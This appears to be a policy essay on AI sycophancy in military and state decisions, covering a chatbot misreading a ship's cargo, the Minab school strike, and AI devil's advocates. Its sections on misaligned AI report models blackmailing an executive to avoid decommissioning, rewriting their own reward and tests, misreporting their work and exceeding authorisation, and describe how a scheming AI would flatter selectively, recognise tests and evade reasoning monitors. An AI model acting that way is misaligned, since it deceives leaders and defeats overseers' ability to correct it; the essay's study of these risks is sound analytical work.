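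Shen Yi, director of an internet governance research institute at Fudan University in Shanghai, blamed the pursuit of speed at the expense of verification. His comments appear in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), published by the state-run *Global Times*. The newspaper has an interest in criticising the US military, but CNN's account of the timing supports him, because officials could have asked where the finding came from before any aircraft took off.

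The late check is also some evidence that human review works, since people found the mistake and stopped the operation. But a review that catches nine in ten false reports has a 65% chance of missing at least one if ten arrive. If similar errors have happened before, the military can't count on finding the next one in time.

### An error, with no sign of flattery

Nothing published suggests that the chatbot was telling the analyst what they wanted to hear. A leading question, such as whether the cargo might be nuclear equipment, could have produced the mistake. But nobody has published the question or the answer, or reported that the analyst hoped for a particular result.

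It is also unknown whether the chatbot's wrong identification came with any caveats. It may have had none, or the analyst may have dropped them, as officials did with the intelligence on Iraq. Either way, the identification reached commanders with far more certainty than the evidence justified. The analyst and the commanders then appear to have shown automation bias.

Precautions against flattery would probably not have prevented this error. Wording a question neutrally does little if the model misreads a cargo manifest however the user asks. Asking several times might have exposed an unstable answer, but the surest protection was to have someone check the finding against the original manifest.

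### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives an estimate of 120 children killed. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) puts the total death toll at more than 150. US investigators considered American forces likely responsible.

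Suspicion soon fell on AI because US forces were planning strikes with the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence. Maven can suggest targets and help staff rank them. It also uses Claude, but the two articles describe Claude's role differently. Albergotti writes that Claude scanned and summarised documents, while The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

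According to a *Los Angeles Times* report summarised by The Decoder, investigators found that the US military had once classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an analyst recorded changes at the site in software that had no link to the official target database, and the note never reached commanders. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating its entry, and the *New York Times* reported that the images they used were seven years old.

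The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in information. Its automated replacement is years late, and Congress's audit office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

### The case for blaming people

Albergotti, whose sources include former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, argues that AI was not to blame. The school stood in an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound, and US planners would have chosen the compound in advance from a list of targets compiled over decades. AI mostly helps the US military find unknown or moving targets. People would also have checked the target again in the last day or two before the strike. They missed new walls and a separate entrance on satellite images, and public information about the school.

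This explanation of the error's origin is convincing, because the building's classification was already out of date in 2019, before the military had chatbots like Claude. Albergotti's further suggestion that AI would have avoided the mistake is less convincing. An internet search could have found the school only if someone had connected the software to public sources and had it check each target, and no such check stopped the strike even though Maven was already in use.

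AI may also have made an old error more dangerous by speeding up the bombing. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that US forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days and that human review of lethal decisions was underfunded. If one database entry in 1,000 wrongly lists a civilian building as military, a campaign against 100 targets will probably avoid all such buildings, but one against 3,000 will hit about three. Reviewing 1,000 targets for half an hour each would take 500 hours.

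Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's Project Maven, sees human failures. He told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for not verifying its intelligence, and that targeting as a profession had declined during two decades of counterterrorism. But he also warned, in Albergotti's article, that the military could come to rely too heavily on machine outputs and cut short human review.

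### Did commanders bypass warnings at Minab?

Commanders reportedly bypassed warnings that the databases behind the AI system were severely out of date, according to a newsletter by Aaron Parnas that Sommer (2026) reposted on social media. The newsletter doesn't name the original report. The senators' letter, as IANS quotes it, says only that an AI targeting platform reportedly relied on outdated geographical data.

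If the accusation refers to the 2019 note, it conflicts with the *Los Angeles Times* account, in which the note never reached the people accused of bypassing it. The accusation is more plausible if it refers to the databases in general, whose faults had been public for years, though a commander who knew that some entries were old might still not have known that this one was wrong.

The best test would be whether the command carried out target vetting, an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It remains unclear whether anyone started the procedure.

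None of the accounts describes a chatbot telling a commander what he wanted to hear about the school. The closest parallel is Lim's warning that software in China's army can repeat bad records in a form that looks precise. The remedy at Minab would have been fairly simple. Some targeting experts want software to check each target against public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person for review.

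### Did flattering AI encourage the decision for war?

Early in the war, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of generative AI, suggested that AI might have contributed to poor US strategy. *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations* starts from a diplomat's remark that the United States had underestimated Iran's resilience and overestimated the chances of regime change. The diplomat presumed that AI had contributed to the strategy. Marcus argues that generative AI would have given poor strategic advice because it lacks a robust model of the world, copes poorly with new situations and tends towards sycophancy. He finds it easy to imagine that some senior Pentagon leaders succumbed to the flattery.

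Marcus calls his piece a "hot take" and gives no evidence that any leader asked a chatbot whether to attack Iran. His first two reasons would also explain bad advice without flattery, although AI systems' recent forecasting results have made those reasons less persuasive. A reader commented that, when asked just before the war, DeepSeek had put the odds of installing an acceptable government in Tehran at basically zero. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests that a chatbot could have advised against the war.

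Trump's reported session with Grok before the Venezuela raid could have made him more willing to trust a chatbot on Iran, but no evidence has emerged that he consulted one.

### Warnings that reached the president

Accounts of the White House debate offer a simpler explanation that doesn't involve AI. *When Warning Loses to Permission*, an essay on the national security law website Just Security, argues that the intelligence agencies did their job. They assessed Iran's capabilities, acknowledged uncertainty about its nuclear timetable and warned that Iran could threaten shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, but Trump went to war anyway.

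In early February the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told Trump that an attack could quickly shatter Iran's forces and perhaps bring down its government. Several of Trump's advisers disagreed. The CIA director, John Ratcliffe, reportedly called the regime-change scenario "farcical", and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, dismissed it with a swear word. Vice President JD Vance reportedly expressed doubts about escalation. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, set out the risks without making a recommendation.

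The essay calls the result "permission capture", in which sound intelligence loses influence because the president prefers advice that permits action. In the case of Iraq, by contrast, many of the doubts never reached the leaders. If the essay is right, more accurate advice from an analyst or a chatbot would not have been enough to prevent the war.

This account may be unreliable because it relies on news reports of private meetings, and officials have an interest in telling reporters that they opposed a war that went badly. Officials who rejected regime change also may not have opposed an attack, since a president could have accepted that the government would survive and still have wanted to damage Iran's forces or its nuclear programme. The essay considers the view that Trump made a defensible choice between contested opinions, but rejects it because most senior security officials bluntly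 dismissed regime change. That is a good answer on regime change but a weaker one on the war as a whole.

### When a flattering chatbot could still matter

Even if Trump heard the warnings, a chatbot's support could in principle have made a difference. Suppose a leader gives a war a 50% chance of quick success. One ally predicts quick success, and three advisers predict the opposite. The leader believes each of them judges independently and is right 80% of the time. A chatbot that merely echoes the leader also predicts quick success, and the leader mistakes it for another independent, equally reliable adviser.

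| What the leader does with the three warnings | Belief in success without the chatbot | Belief after the chatbot's "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Gives each its full weight | 6% | 20% |
| Treats them as a single opinion | 50% | 80% |
| Ignores them | 80% | 94% |

If the leader would go to war when more than 60% sure, the chatbot changes the decision only if the leader has treated the three warnings as one. A leader who gives all three full weight stays out of the war despite the chatbot, and one who ignores them attacks even without it. The Just Security account comes closest to the case of a leader who ignores the warnings. In that case, flattery would change the decision only if the leader wanted to be more than 80% sure before attacking.

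The essay describes Trump as unusually responsive to praise and to "the last confident voice in the room". Netanyahu had already made a confident case for war, so there is no need to assume that a chatbot did too, although a chatbot could easily be the last voice because it is available after the advisers have gone home.

Just Security recommends that Congress receive the intelligence agencies' assessments from before any use of force, including their confidence levels and dissents. If those records also included leaders' chatbot conversations, investigators could see whether a model had encouraged a war that human advisers warned against.

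### How the war fits the chain from training to crisis

| Link in the chain | Chinese ship | School in Minab | Decision for war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training leaves a habit of flattery or overconfidence | Unknown | No evidence | No evidence |
| An AI gives bad advice on a real decision | Yes, according to CNN | Unclear | No evidence |
| People trust the AI too much | Yes, the analyst and commanders | Unclear | No evidence |
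| The group misses or repeats the error | Repeated it, then caught it | Several reviews missed outdated data | Senior advisers reportedly objected |
| The error leads to action in a crisis | Forces prepared to board | The strike went ahead | The war went ahead, with no known AI role |

The ship incident is the best evidence from the war that an AI error can pass through a military organisation and nearly cause a confrontation. It began with an analyst's routine question, so safeguards on only the leader's own conversations with AI would not have caught it. The incident provides no evidence about flattery, because nobody has shown that the chatbot's answer depended on what anyone wanted. To show that, investigators would need the original conversation, and preferably they would also give the same model the same manifest without the analyst's expectations.

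## Flattery as a strategy of a misaligned AI

AI models usually flatter people because they were trained on human approval. But an AI pursuing a goal its developers never intended might also use strategic flattery, agreeing with a leader to gain trust or influence. Investigators could read every message between a leader and a chatbot and still not know which kind of flattery they had found. No published evidence shows a deployed model flattering a leader strategically. The possibility still matters because such an AI would be much harder to catch than one that flatters out of habit.

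### How a strategic flatterer would behave

A habitual flatterer tends to agree with a user's opinions, even silly ones. An AI that used agreement to pursue a goal of its own would be more selective. Suppose its goal was to get a ministry to connect it to more of the government's networks. It would answer factual questions accurately, because the minister's staff check facts. It would agree with the minister where nobody can check, for example about whether a speech was statesmanlike. It would also object now and then, because an adviser who never objects looks like a flatterer. When the minister asked whether to approve the connection, the AI would use the trust it had built up to argue for approval.

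The AI might not flatter the minister at all on that last question, since a minister who opposed the connection would need persuading. If it misled the minister on one decision in 200 and gave sound advice on the others, its overall record would look excellent, at 99.5% sound.

### An adviser who may be an enemy

The economics paper *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a decision-maker who must decide whether to trust an adviser with unknown motives. The adviser may be a friend, who shares the decision-maker's aims, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The decision-maker can't tell which from the advice alone, but learns after each decision whether the advice was true. An enemy therefore has reason to be accurate and useful for a time, and then to "cash in" on its reputation by misleading the decision-maker when enough is at stake.

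When an enemy adviser lies depends on the stakes and on how long it expects to last. Suppose it can mislead the leader once before losing all trust. Lying today would gain it 1, and lying about a decision four rounds from now would gain it 10. If the leader has a 10% chance of replacing the adviser in each round, waiting is worth 10 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.6, so the enemy tells the truth today. If the chance is 50%, waiting is worth only about 0.6, so the enemy lies at once. Replacing advisers more often can therefore make an enemy lie earlier, about a smaller decision, where the lie does less damage and exposes the enemy.

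Honest advice is stronger evidence that an adviser is a friend when enemies lie more often. Suppose the leader starts out 80% sure that the adviser is a friend, which is odds of 4 to 1, and friends always tell the truth. If enemies lie in half of all rounds, a friend is twice as likely as an enemy to be honest in any given round, so each honest round doubles the odds that the adviser is a friend.

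| Honest rounds so far | Belief in a friend if enemies lie half the time | If enemies lie one time in ten | If enemies wait for the big decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 89% | 82% | 80% |
| 2 | 94% | 83% | 80% |
| 4 | 98% | 86% | 80% |

A leader who expects enemies to be impatient will be more than 90% sure that an adviser is a friend after two honest rounds. But if enemies are patient, even four honest rounds are no evidence of friendship, because a friend and an enemy would both have been honest. After those four rounds, the leader would think that about 2 in 100 such advisers were enemies, when the true number was still 20.

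In the equilibrium of an economic model, the leader anticipates the enemy's strategy and avoids this mistake, but real leaders may not. They also often never find out whether strategic advice was right, so an enemy could mislead them several times and keep their trust. A leader who can't check advice may judge it by whether it sounds right, which gives the enemy a reason to flatter as well as to tell the truth.

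### Saints, sycophants and schemers

Cotra (2021), in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, compares people training an AI to an eight-year-old who has inherited a huge company and must hire an adult to run it. Some candidates are saints, who sincerely want to help. Others are sycophants, who want the child's approval even if they have to earn it in ways the child would reject. Still others are schemers, who have aims of their own and please the child only to get the job. The child can't tell them apart, because all three types do well in the interview and the trial period.

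Cotra uses "sycophant" more broadly than most researchers do. Her sycophant might falsify the accounts as well as praise the child. Her distinction between sycophants and schemers matters most after the hiring. A sycophant still wants approval once hired, so it would do better work if the child became a better judge, whereas a schemer stops pleasing the child when it no longer needs to.

People disagree about whether training would produce schemers. Those who expect it to point out that an AI with almost any long-term goal would have a reason to perform well in training, if it understood that poor performance would lead developers to change it. Very few of those goals are the one the developers wanted. Sceptics answer that training doesn't select goals at random. A simple tendency to please earns the same reward as a hidden goal plus a plan to conceal it, and training may well produce the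 simple tendency first. Neither argument settles how likely schemers are, so much of the evidence has to come from experiments.

### Winning over one ruler

The historian Harari, in *The easiest way for an AI to seize power*, thinks that an AI could do better by "ingratiating itself with some paranoid Tiberius" than by escaping from a laboratory. He considers such a takeover far more likely than a robot rebellion, and easier in an authoritarian regime than in a democracy. For it to happen, he says, the people at the top still only need to trust the algorithm enough.

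The Roman emperor Tiberius withdrew to the island of Capri in AD 26 and relied heavily on Sejanus, the commander of his guard, for news from Rome. Sejanus used that position against his rivals until Tiberius had him executed in 31. According to the ancient historian Josephus, the emperor's sister-in-law Antonia had sent him a warning about Sejanus. If so, Tiberius could still hear from a rival adviser despite his isolation.

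Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of winning over any one person. It then has a 20% chance of capturing a regime in which one ruler decides. If it needs five members of a committee of nine, and each judges independently, its chance falls to about 2%. The committee offers less protection if all nine members get their briefings from the same AI.

Democracies also leave some decisions to one person. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent, so for that decision the AI would need to persuade only the president. Dictators may be harder to persuade than Harari suggests, because a ruler who suspects everyone may also suspect the engineers who built the AI. Harari's argument is strongest for a ruler who distrusts people but believes software has no ambitions.

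### Hidden loyalties

A person could also give an AI its hidden goal. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-enabled coups* that a small group could use AI to seize power. One of their concerns is AI with secret loyalties. For example, a company's chief executive might have engineers train a government's advisory system to favour the executive's interests while appearing to serve everyone.

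An AI deliberately trained to have a secret loyalty would look to the leader it advises much like an AI that acquired its goal by accident. Investigators, however, may find records or accomplices, because somebody had to plan the training. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI developers audit their systems for secret loyalties, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

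An audit can miss a loyalty that shows only in rare circumstances. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes experiments in which Anthropic researchers trained "sleeper agents", models that behaved normally until a trigger appeared. These models passed standard safety tests, and the hidden behaviour survived further safety training. Because the researchers planted the behaviour deliberately, the result is better evidence for the worry about hidden loyalties than for the worry that such goals arise by accident.

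### Rival advisers and missing goals

Leaders rarely have only one adviser, and a strategic flatterer would have to get its false claims past the others. If a second model checks the advice and catches 80% of these claims, 20% get through. If two such models check it and their errors are independent, 4% get through.

Competing models may protect a leader better against deliberate lies than against honest mistakes. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes because they learned from similar data, but two models with different hidden goals would rarely have a reason to tell the same lie. The exceptions are models that were developed from the same earlier model or that the same person has tampered with. The protection also depends on the leader asking the second model, and a trusted AI could discourage that by accurately pointing out that its rival had been wrong before.

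A more basic objection is that many AI systems don't seem to have lasting goals. Sobel's enemy keeps a plan in mind for years, whereas an ordinary chatbot may begin each conversation with no memory of the last and do nothing between messages. The models tested in the nuclear benchmark by Jensen and colleagues often changed their advice when asked the same question again, which is hard to reconcile with a settled goal regarding nuclear war.

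But the strategy doesn't require memory. If training gave every copy of a model the same goal, each copy could work out for itself that it should be accurate on small matters and mislead on large ones. The leader's trust would come from the product's reputation, built by millions of accurate answers to other people.

That shared reputation would also be a weakness. Students ask chatbots to advise imaginary prime ministers, and testers do so thousands of times. If one copy mistook a student or tester for a real leader and deceived them, it could expose every other copy. The plan would therefore work only if the model could tell real decisions from tests, and newer models have been getting better at recognising tests.

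### From flattery to tampering

The best-known experiment linking sycophancy with more serious misconduct is now mainly of historical interest. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks in which it could earn reward dishonestly. In the first, it could do so by agreeing with a user's politics, and in a later one, by altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. They then gave the model access to the code that determined its own reward, which it had not had during training.

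The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.1%), and in seven of these it also altered the tests that might have revealed the change. A model without the special training never rewrote its reward in 100,000 trials. Retraining the first model not to flatter made tampering rarer but didn't end it. The results suggest that small dishonest habits can lead to larger ones. But tampering was rare, and the model had not flattered anyone as part of a plan to gain access to the code.

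Later work found a similar spread in newer models. CNAS reports that models that learn to cheat on their training tasks can become more likely to sabotage and deceive elsewhere. Standard safety training made them behave well on prompts like those it used, but not on some other tasks. Telling the models during the original training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the spread, apparently because they no longer learned to see themselves as breaking rules.

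### Deception in recent models

In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, models working in a simulated company read emails showing that an executive was having an affair and that the models themselves faced decommissioning. Leading models regularly tried to blackmail the executive, using threats rather than flattery to gain influence. Critics have reasonably called the set-up unrealistic, and CNAS notes that misbehaviour has so far been more severe in experiments than in real use.

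Milder deception does occur in realistic conditions. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on conversations typical of ordinary use and compared what the model told users with its written reasoning. In some cases the model knowingly invented facts and citations, or claimed to have done things it had not.

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them. According to *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026), Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorisation" and in how it told users about its work.

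A president's office should worry about a model that misreports its own work, whatever the reason. But Jain's statement doesn't attribute the false reports to a hidden goal. A model could learn to exaggerate only because graders reward work that looks finished, which would make it a sycophant in Cotra's sense, not a schemer. The episode is also some evidence that a developer's tests can catch deception before release, at least when the deception is frequent.

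CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* similarly stresses that many of the most alarming results come from staged experiments and do not mean deployed systems are plotting against people.

### The power to persuade

A strategic flatterer would also have to change a leader's mind when it mattered, and chatbots are fairly good at changing minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) describes experiments in which nearly 77,000 British adults discussed politics with 19 models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing it well made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added little. The most persuasive models filled their answers with information, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

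This fits the earlier finding that one-sided facts move people more than praise does. It is mildly good news for a leader with a competent staff, because the staff can check facts. It also means an AI could mislead a leader while staying polite and avoiding compliments. However, the experiment measured only how well the models could persuade people of positions that researchers had assigned.

The same ability can correct mistakes. Fortune (2025) cites research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories. The article covers OpenAI's decision that April to stop requiring tests of its models for some kinds of large-scale persuasion. To meet new laws, OpenAI published a separate framework in 2026 that does cover harmful manipulation.

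### Delusion as a security threat

*Manipulating minds*, a study by Treyger, Matveyenko and Ayer for the think tank RAND, examined whether chatbots could threaten national security through an extreme form of influence, by causing or worsening delusions. Some people call this AI-induced psychosis. The leading explanation is a loop in which a vulnerable person states a false belief, a sycophantic chatbot supports it, and the person returns with a stronger version.

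The evidence is thin. Kiplinger's *A Scary Emerging AI Threat* reports that the study found 49 documented cases, about half of them in people with earlier mental health conditions. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) has since used the chat logs of people with delusional thinking to model how such a loop builds and fades. Because the logs were chosen for delusional thinking, they can show how a delusion grows but not how often ordinary users develop one.

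*Manipulating Minds* considers accidental reinforcement of delusions, deliberate use by an adversary, and a severely misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI, a future AI with broadly human-level abilities or better). It expects accidental cases to be few and not concentrated among people who matter to national security. It is more concerned about an adversary or a misaligned AGI targeting particular people whose impaired judgement could do wide damage. Kiplinger gives the example of an official who comes to believe that a chatbot is sentient and must be obeyed.

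Even so, driving a leader mad would be a clumsy way for an AI to gain influence. Aides would probably notice, and a leader who lost office would no longer be useful to it. A leader who remained sane, popular and slightly too trusting would be far more useful. The study also describes practical limits on all three possibilities, and it is difficult to turn a false belief into a particular action.

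### Telling a strategy from a habit

Researchers could look for strategic flattery by changing one feature of a question at a time.

| What the testers change | Habitual flatterer | Strategic flatterer |
|---|---|---|
| The leader's stated preference | Advice follows the preference | Advice follows it only where the AI has nothing at stake |
| Whether anyone will check the answer | Little change | More accurate if someone will |
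| Whether the plan would serve the AI's goal | Little change | More favourable if it would |

The first test detects habitual flattery, but an AI that flatters strategically could pass it. On a decision that mattered to the AI, it would make the same recommendation whichever way the minister leaned, and the ministry might mistake this for independence.

The second test is more useful but can mislead in the other direction. Training often rewards accuracy only on questions with checkable answers, so a model may have learned to take more care with those questions without having any strategic aim.

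Researchers can measure whether a chief executive's bonus changes a model's advice, as So and Imas showed, and the same method would work for the model's own interests. Testers could ask the model whether a ministry should give network access to it or to a rival company's model. A single biased answer would prove little, since the model might have read more praise of its maker's products. Bias towards the same end on many unrelated questions, such as access, staffing and the choice of supplier, would be much harder to explain as a habit learned from training text.

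All three tests are less useful if the model recognises them. CNAS reports that on some misalignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be being tested, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the network associated with that suspicion, the model misbehaved more. Repeating a test with those parts suppressed is therefore a good way to check a result that shows no misbehaviour, but it requires access to the model's internals, which most governments that buy AI don't have.

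The most direct evidence of strategic flattery would be written reasoning in which a model planned to agree with a leader now to gain something later. Finding no such reasoning is less informative, because training a model not to write down bad intentions may only teach it to hide them. OpenAI found in 2026 that GPT-6 Astra-class models could evade the systems that monitor their reasoning, mostly when testers told them to try. In the same evaluations, Astra was less likely overall than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions.

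An office can also be more selective about which advice it re-examines. A random check of 20 decisions out of 200 will usually reveal a habit of flattery, but if a strategic flatterer misled the minister on only one decision, the check has only a 10% chance of including it. Checking the 20 most important decisions would improve those odds, provided that the office also considers what might be important to an AI, such as a request for network access that a minister could easily regard as routine.

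## AI critics and organised dissent

An office concerned about flattery can assign someone to disagree. Governments assigned people to this role long before they had chatbots, and researchers have begun testing AI in it.

### Four ways to organise disagreement

| Method | What happens | What a cabinet planning a blockade would hear |
|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocacy | Someone attacks the favoured plan, whatever they believe | Reasons the blockade would fail |
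| Dialectical inquiry | Two sides build rival plans from opposite assumptions and debate them | A case for the blockade that assumes the enemy will run out of fuel, and a case for talks that assumes it won't |
| Multiple advocacy | Advisers who really disagree argue in front of the leader | The navy's case for a blockade and the foreign ministry's case for talks |
| Red team | Staff play the adversary | How the enemy would get round the blockade |

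In 1972, the political scientist Alexander George proposed multiple advocacy for American presidents. He wanted a neutral official to keep the debate among advisers fair, because an adviser with less staff, information or access to the president can be right and still lose the argument. Red teams instead help analysts reason from the adversary's values rather than their own, according to Hanauer and Connell (2024) in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*.

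Laboratory results mostly favour organised dissent. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that past research also found both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry more effective than expert advice given without built-in conflict.

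It is less clear whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, had 25 groups work on a planning problem. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than groups using dialectical inquiry, but took longer. A 1986 experiment by Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan found that dialectical inquiry produced the better assumptions. Groups in that experiment that only sought consensus made worse recommendations but were happier with one another. This helps explain why leaders rarely keep a devil's advocate for long.

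### Assigned and sincere dissent

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubts that an assigned critic can replace a real one. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments. Participants discussed a compensation case with people whose arguments the researchers had written in advance. Two agreed with the participant that the payment should be low. In some versions a third argued for a high payment, either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, and the wording was identical in both cases.

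Participants who faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their original view. In a 2001 follow-up by Nemeth and colleagues, groups found more and better solutions with a sincere dissenter than with any of three kinds of devil's advocate, including one who believed the assigned position and was known by the group to believe it. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

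Schwenk's and Nemeth's results are compatible. An assigned critic seems to be better than none but worse than a colleague who sincerely disagrees. De Dreu and Weingart also cite an experiment in which teams made better decisions when their members had disagreed before the discussion began.

This is a problem for AI critics, because a chatbot told to object is playing a role. An office could get closer to sincere dissent by asking several models a neutral question about the plan and using one that opposed it as the critic. Nobody seems to have tested whether people would take such a critic more seriously.

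### Israel's devil's advocates

After the surprise attack of 1973, Israeli Military Intelligence set up a unit to argue against its assessments. Israelis call the unit Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud that means roughly "on the contrary". INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*, a review of a book about the unit, reports that the unit's influence rose and fell over five decades with how much the head of Military Intelligence trusted the head of the unit.

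By 2023 little of the unit was left. Hanauer and Connell count one civilian and a small number of reservists. All Israel News' *IDF implements radical changes in its intelligence branch after Oct 7 failures* reports a staff of two officers, who could review only the research division's assessments. In *7 October*, Bar (2024), a former senior Israeli intelligence officer, writes that the unit had lost staff, rank and finally relevance.

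Before the Hamas attack of 7 October, most of the security establishment believed that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* reports that the unit's head challenged this belief in notes to senior military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September, and again at meetings on 26 and 27 September. He expected Hamas to start a confrontation soon, partly because Israel was moving towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia.

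This account comes from a letter the officer wrote two months after the attack, so hindsight may have made the warning seem clearer than it was. As reported, the warning also included no date or plan of attack. A minister who believed it might still have prepared for rockets or a kidnapping instead of a mass invasion.

Hanauer and Connell doubt that a larger unit would have changed anything, because the leaders were unwilling to be persuaded. Senior officers had also dismissed warnings from border sentries and from an analyst who had studied Hamas's attack plan. *Bringing Politics Back In*, a 2024 article on the surprise attack, argues that the political priorities of civilian leaders explain whether they challenge, discount or ignore the warnings they get. According to Bar, the prime minister also met the head of Military Intelligence only once in the government's first year, whereas such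 meetings had previously taken place at least every three weeks.

Another reason may apply to any official critic. If a unit objects to every assessment, right or wrong, the fact that it objects has a likelihood ratio of 1, like the "yes" of an adviser who always agrees. Leaders can learn only from the unit's arguments, which they have to read. The book that INSS reviewed makes a similar point, judging the unit by whether it stimulates competition between interpretations rather than by how often it is right.

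Military Intelligence has since enlarged the unit, extended its authority to the whole directorate and put a brigadier general in charge, according to All Israel News. Higher rank should help with access, but perhaps not with trust. Ynetnews' *Israeli intelligence reservists allege IDF stuck in pre-October 7 mindset, demand accountability* reports that dozens of reservists have complained that the directorate still silences dissent. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel’s October 7 Intelligence Failures* recommends training all analysts to question assumptions instead of depending on a few official contrarians.

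### A critic of the machine's advice

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment with an AI devil's advocate. In 120 groups of two or three, people predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each member made a prediction, saw one from an AI called RiskComp, discussed the case and then made a final prediction. The researchers had trained RiskComp on biased data, so it did badly on Black defendants with few previous crimes.

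Some groups had no critic, and the rest had one of four GPT-3.5 critics. Each critic challenged either RiskComp's prediction or the majority's, and either posted three objections at the start or responded to people throughout the discussion.

Only the critic that attacked RiskComp and kept answering improved accuracy significantly. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, probably 5 to 7 percentage points. The evidence is weak because four critics were tested, and one result at p = 0.047 could easily be luck. Most of the gain came from the kinds of defendants RiskComp had been trained on. The critic did not reliably stop groups from following RiskComp's mistakes where RiskComp was least reliable.

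The groups with this critic were the most accurate but thought they had done the worst. They rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in groups without a critic. An office that judged critics by how participants felt about the meeting would probably drop the most effective one. Some groups also lost patience with critics that repeated the same points.

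The critics that argued against the majority's opinion had no detectable effect. Chiang and colleagues suggest this was because GPT-3.5 was not persuasive enough or because people felt threatened. Newer models argue much better, but people may still find it easier to give up a machine's recommendation than their own opinion.

### Juniors, seniors and an AI on the junior's side

*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) also tested an AI devil's advocate in groups with senior and junior members. One junior member said, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Junior members felt slightly safer speaking up, but the increase was not statistically significant.

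*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI critics in 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups chose a team leader or a contractor. Instructions steered the seniors towards a safe option and the junior towards a bold one, and the seniors believed they were deciding whether the junior got a bonus. Every group worked once without AI and once with one of two AI systems. One system only posted its own counterarguments, while the other also let the junior send it private objections, which it rephrased and posted as its own.

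The plain counterarguments raised juniors' satisfaction with the decision by about 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. The system that relayed juniors' objections lowered their sense of safety by 1.4 points. Juniors had expected the AI to get their views heard, but they saw the seniors dismiss those views. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

About 80% of the final decisions matched what the seniors wanted. The choices had no right answer, so nobody can say whether the groups should have listened more. The seniors were also strangers playing a role for about 90 minutes. The result is still a reason to be wary of using AI to voice nervous officials' objections. An objection may carry less weight if it seems to come from a chatbot, and the aide who raised it loses the chance to defend it.

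### Groups that have the facts but don't share them

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest improvement. In the study, 138 groups of three people chose among three job candidates. For each candidate, each member saw four facts that the whole group had and two that no other member had. The best candidate was obvious only to a group that pooled its private facts.

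GPT-5 followed the discussion in two thirds of the groups, without access to the facts or the right answer. After each message it scored how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or play devil's advocate, and it stepped in when a score passed 70 out of 100. It was most likely to play devil's advocate when people agreed quickly without considering alternatives.

| Help from GPT-5 | Groups in which all three chose the best candidate |
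|---|---|
| None | 15 of 46 (33%) |
| Private messages to each member | 26 of 46 (57%) |
| Messages to the whole group | 26 of 46 (57%) |

People preferred the shared messages to the private ones. Some who received private messages disliked that the AI told each member something different, which would be a fair complaint about any cabinet adviser who did the same.

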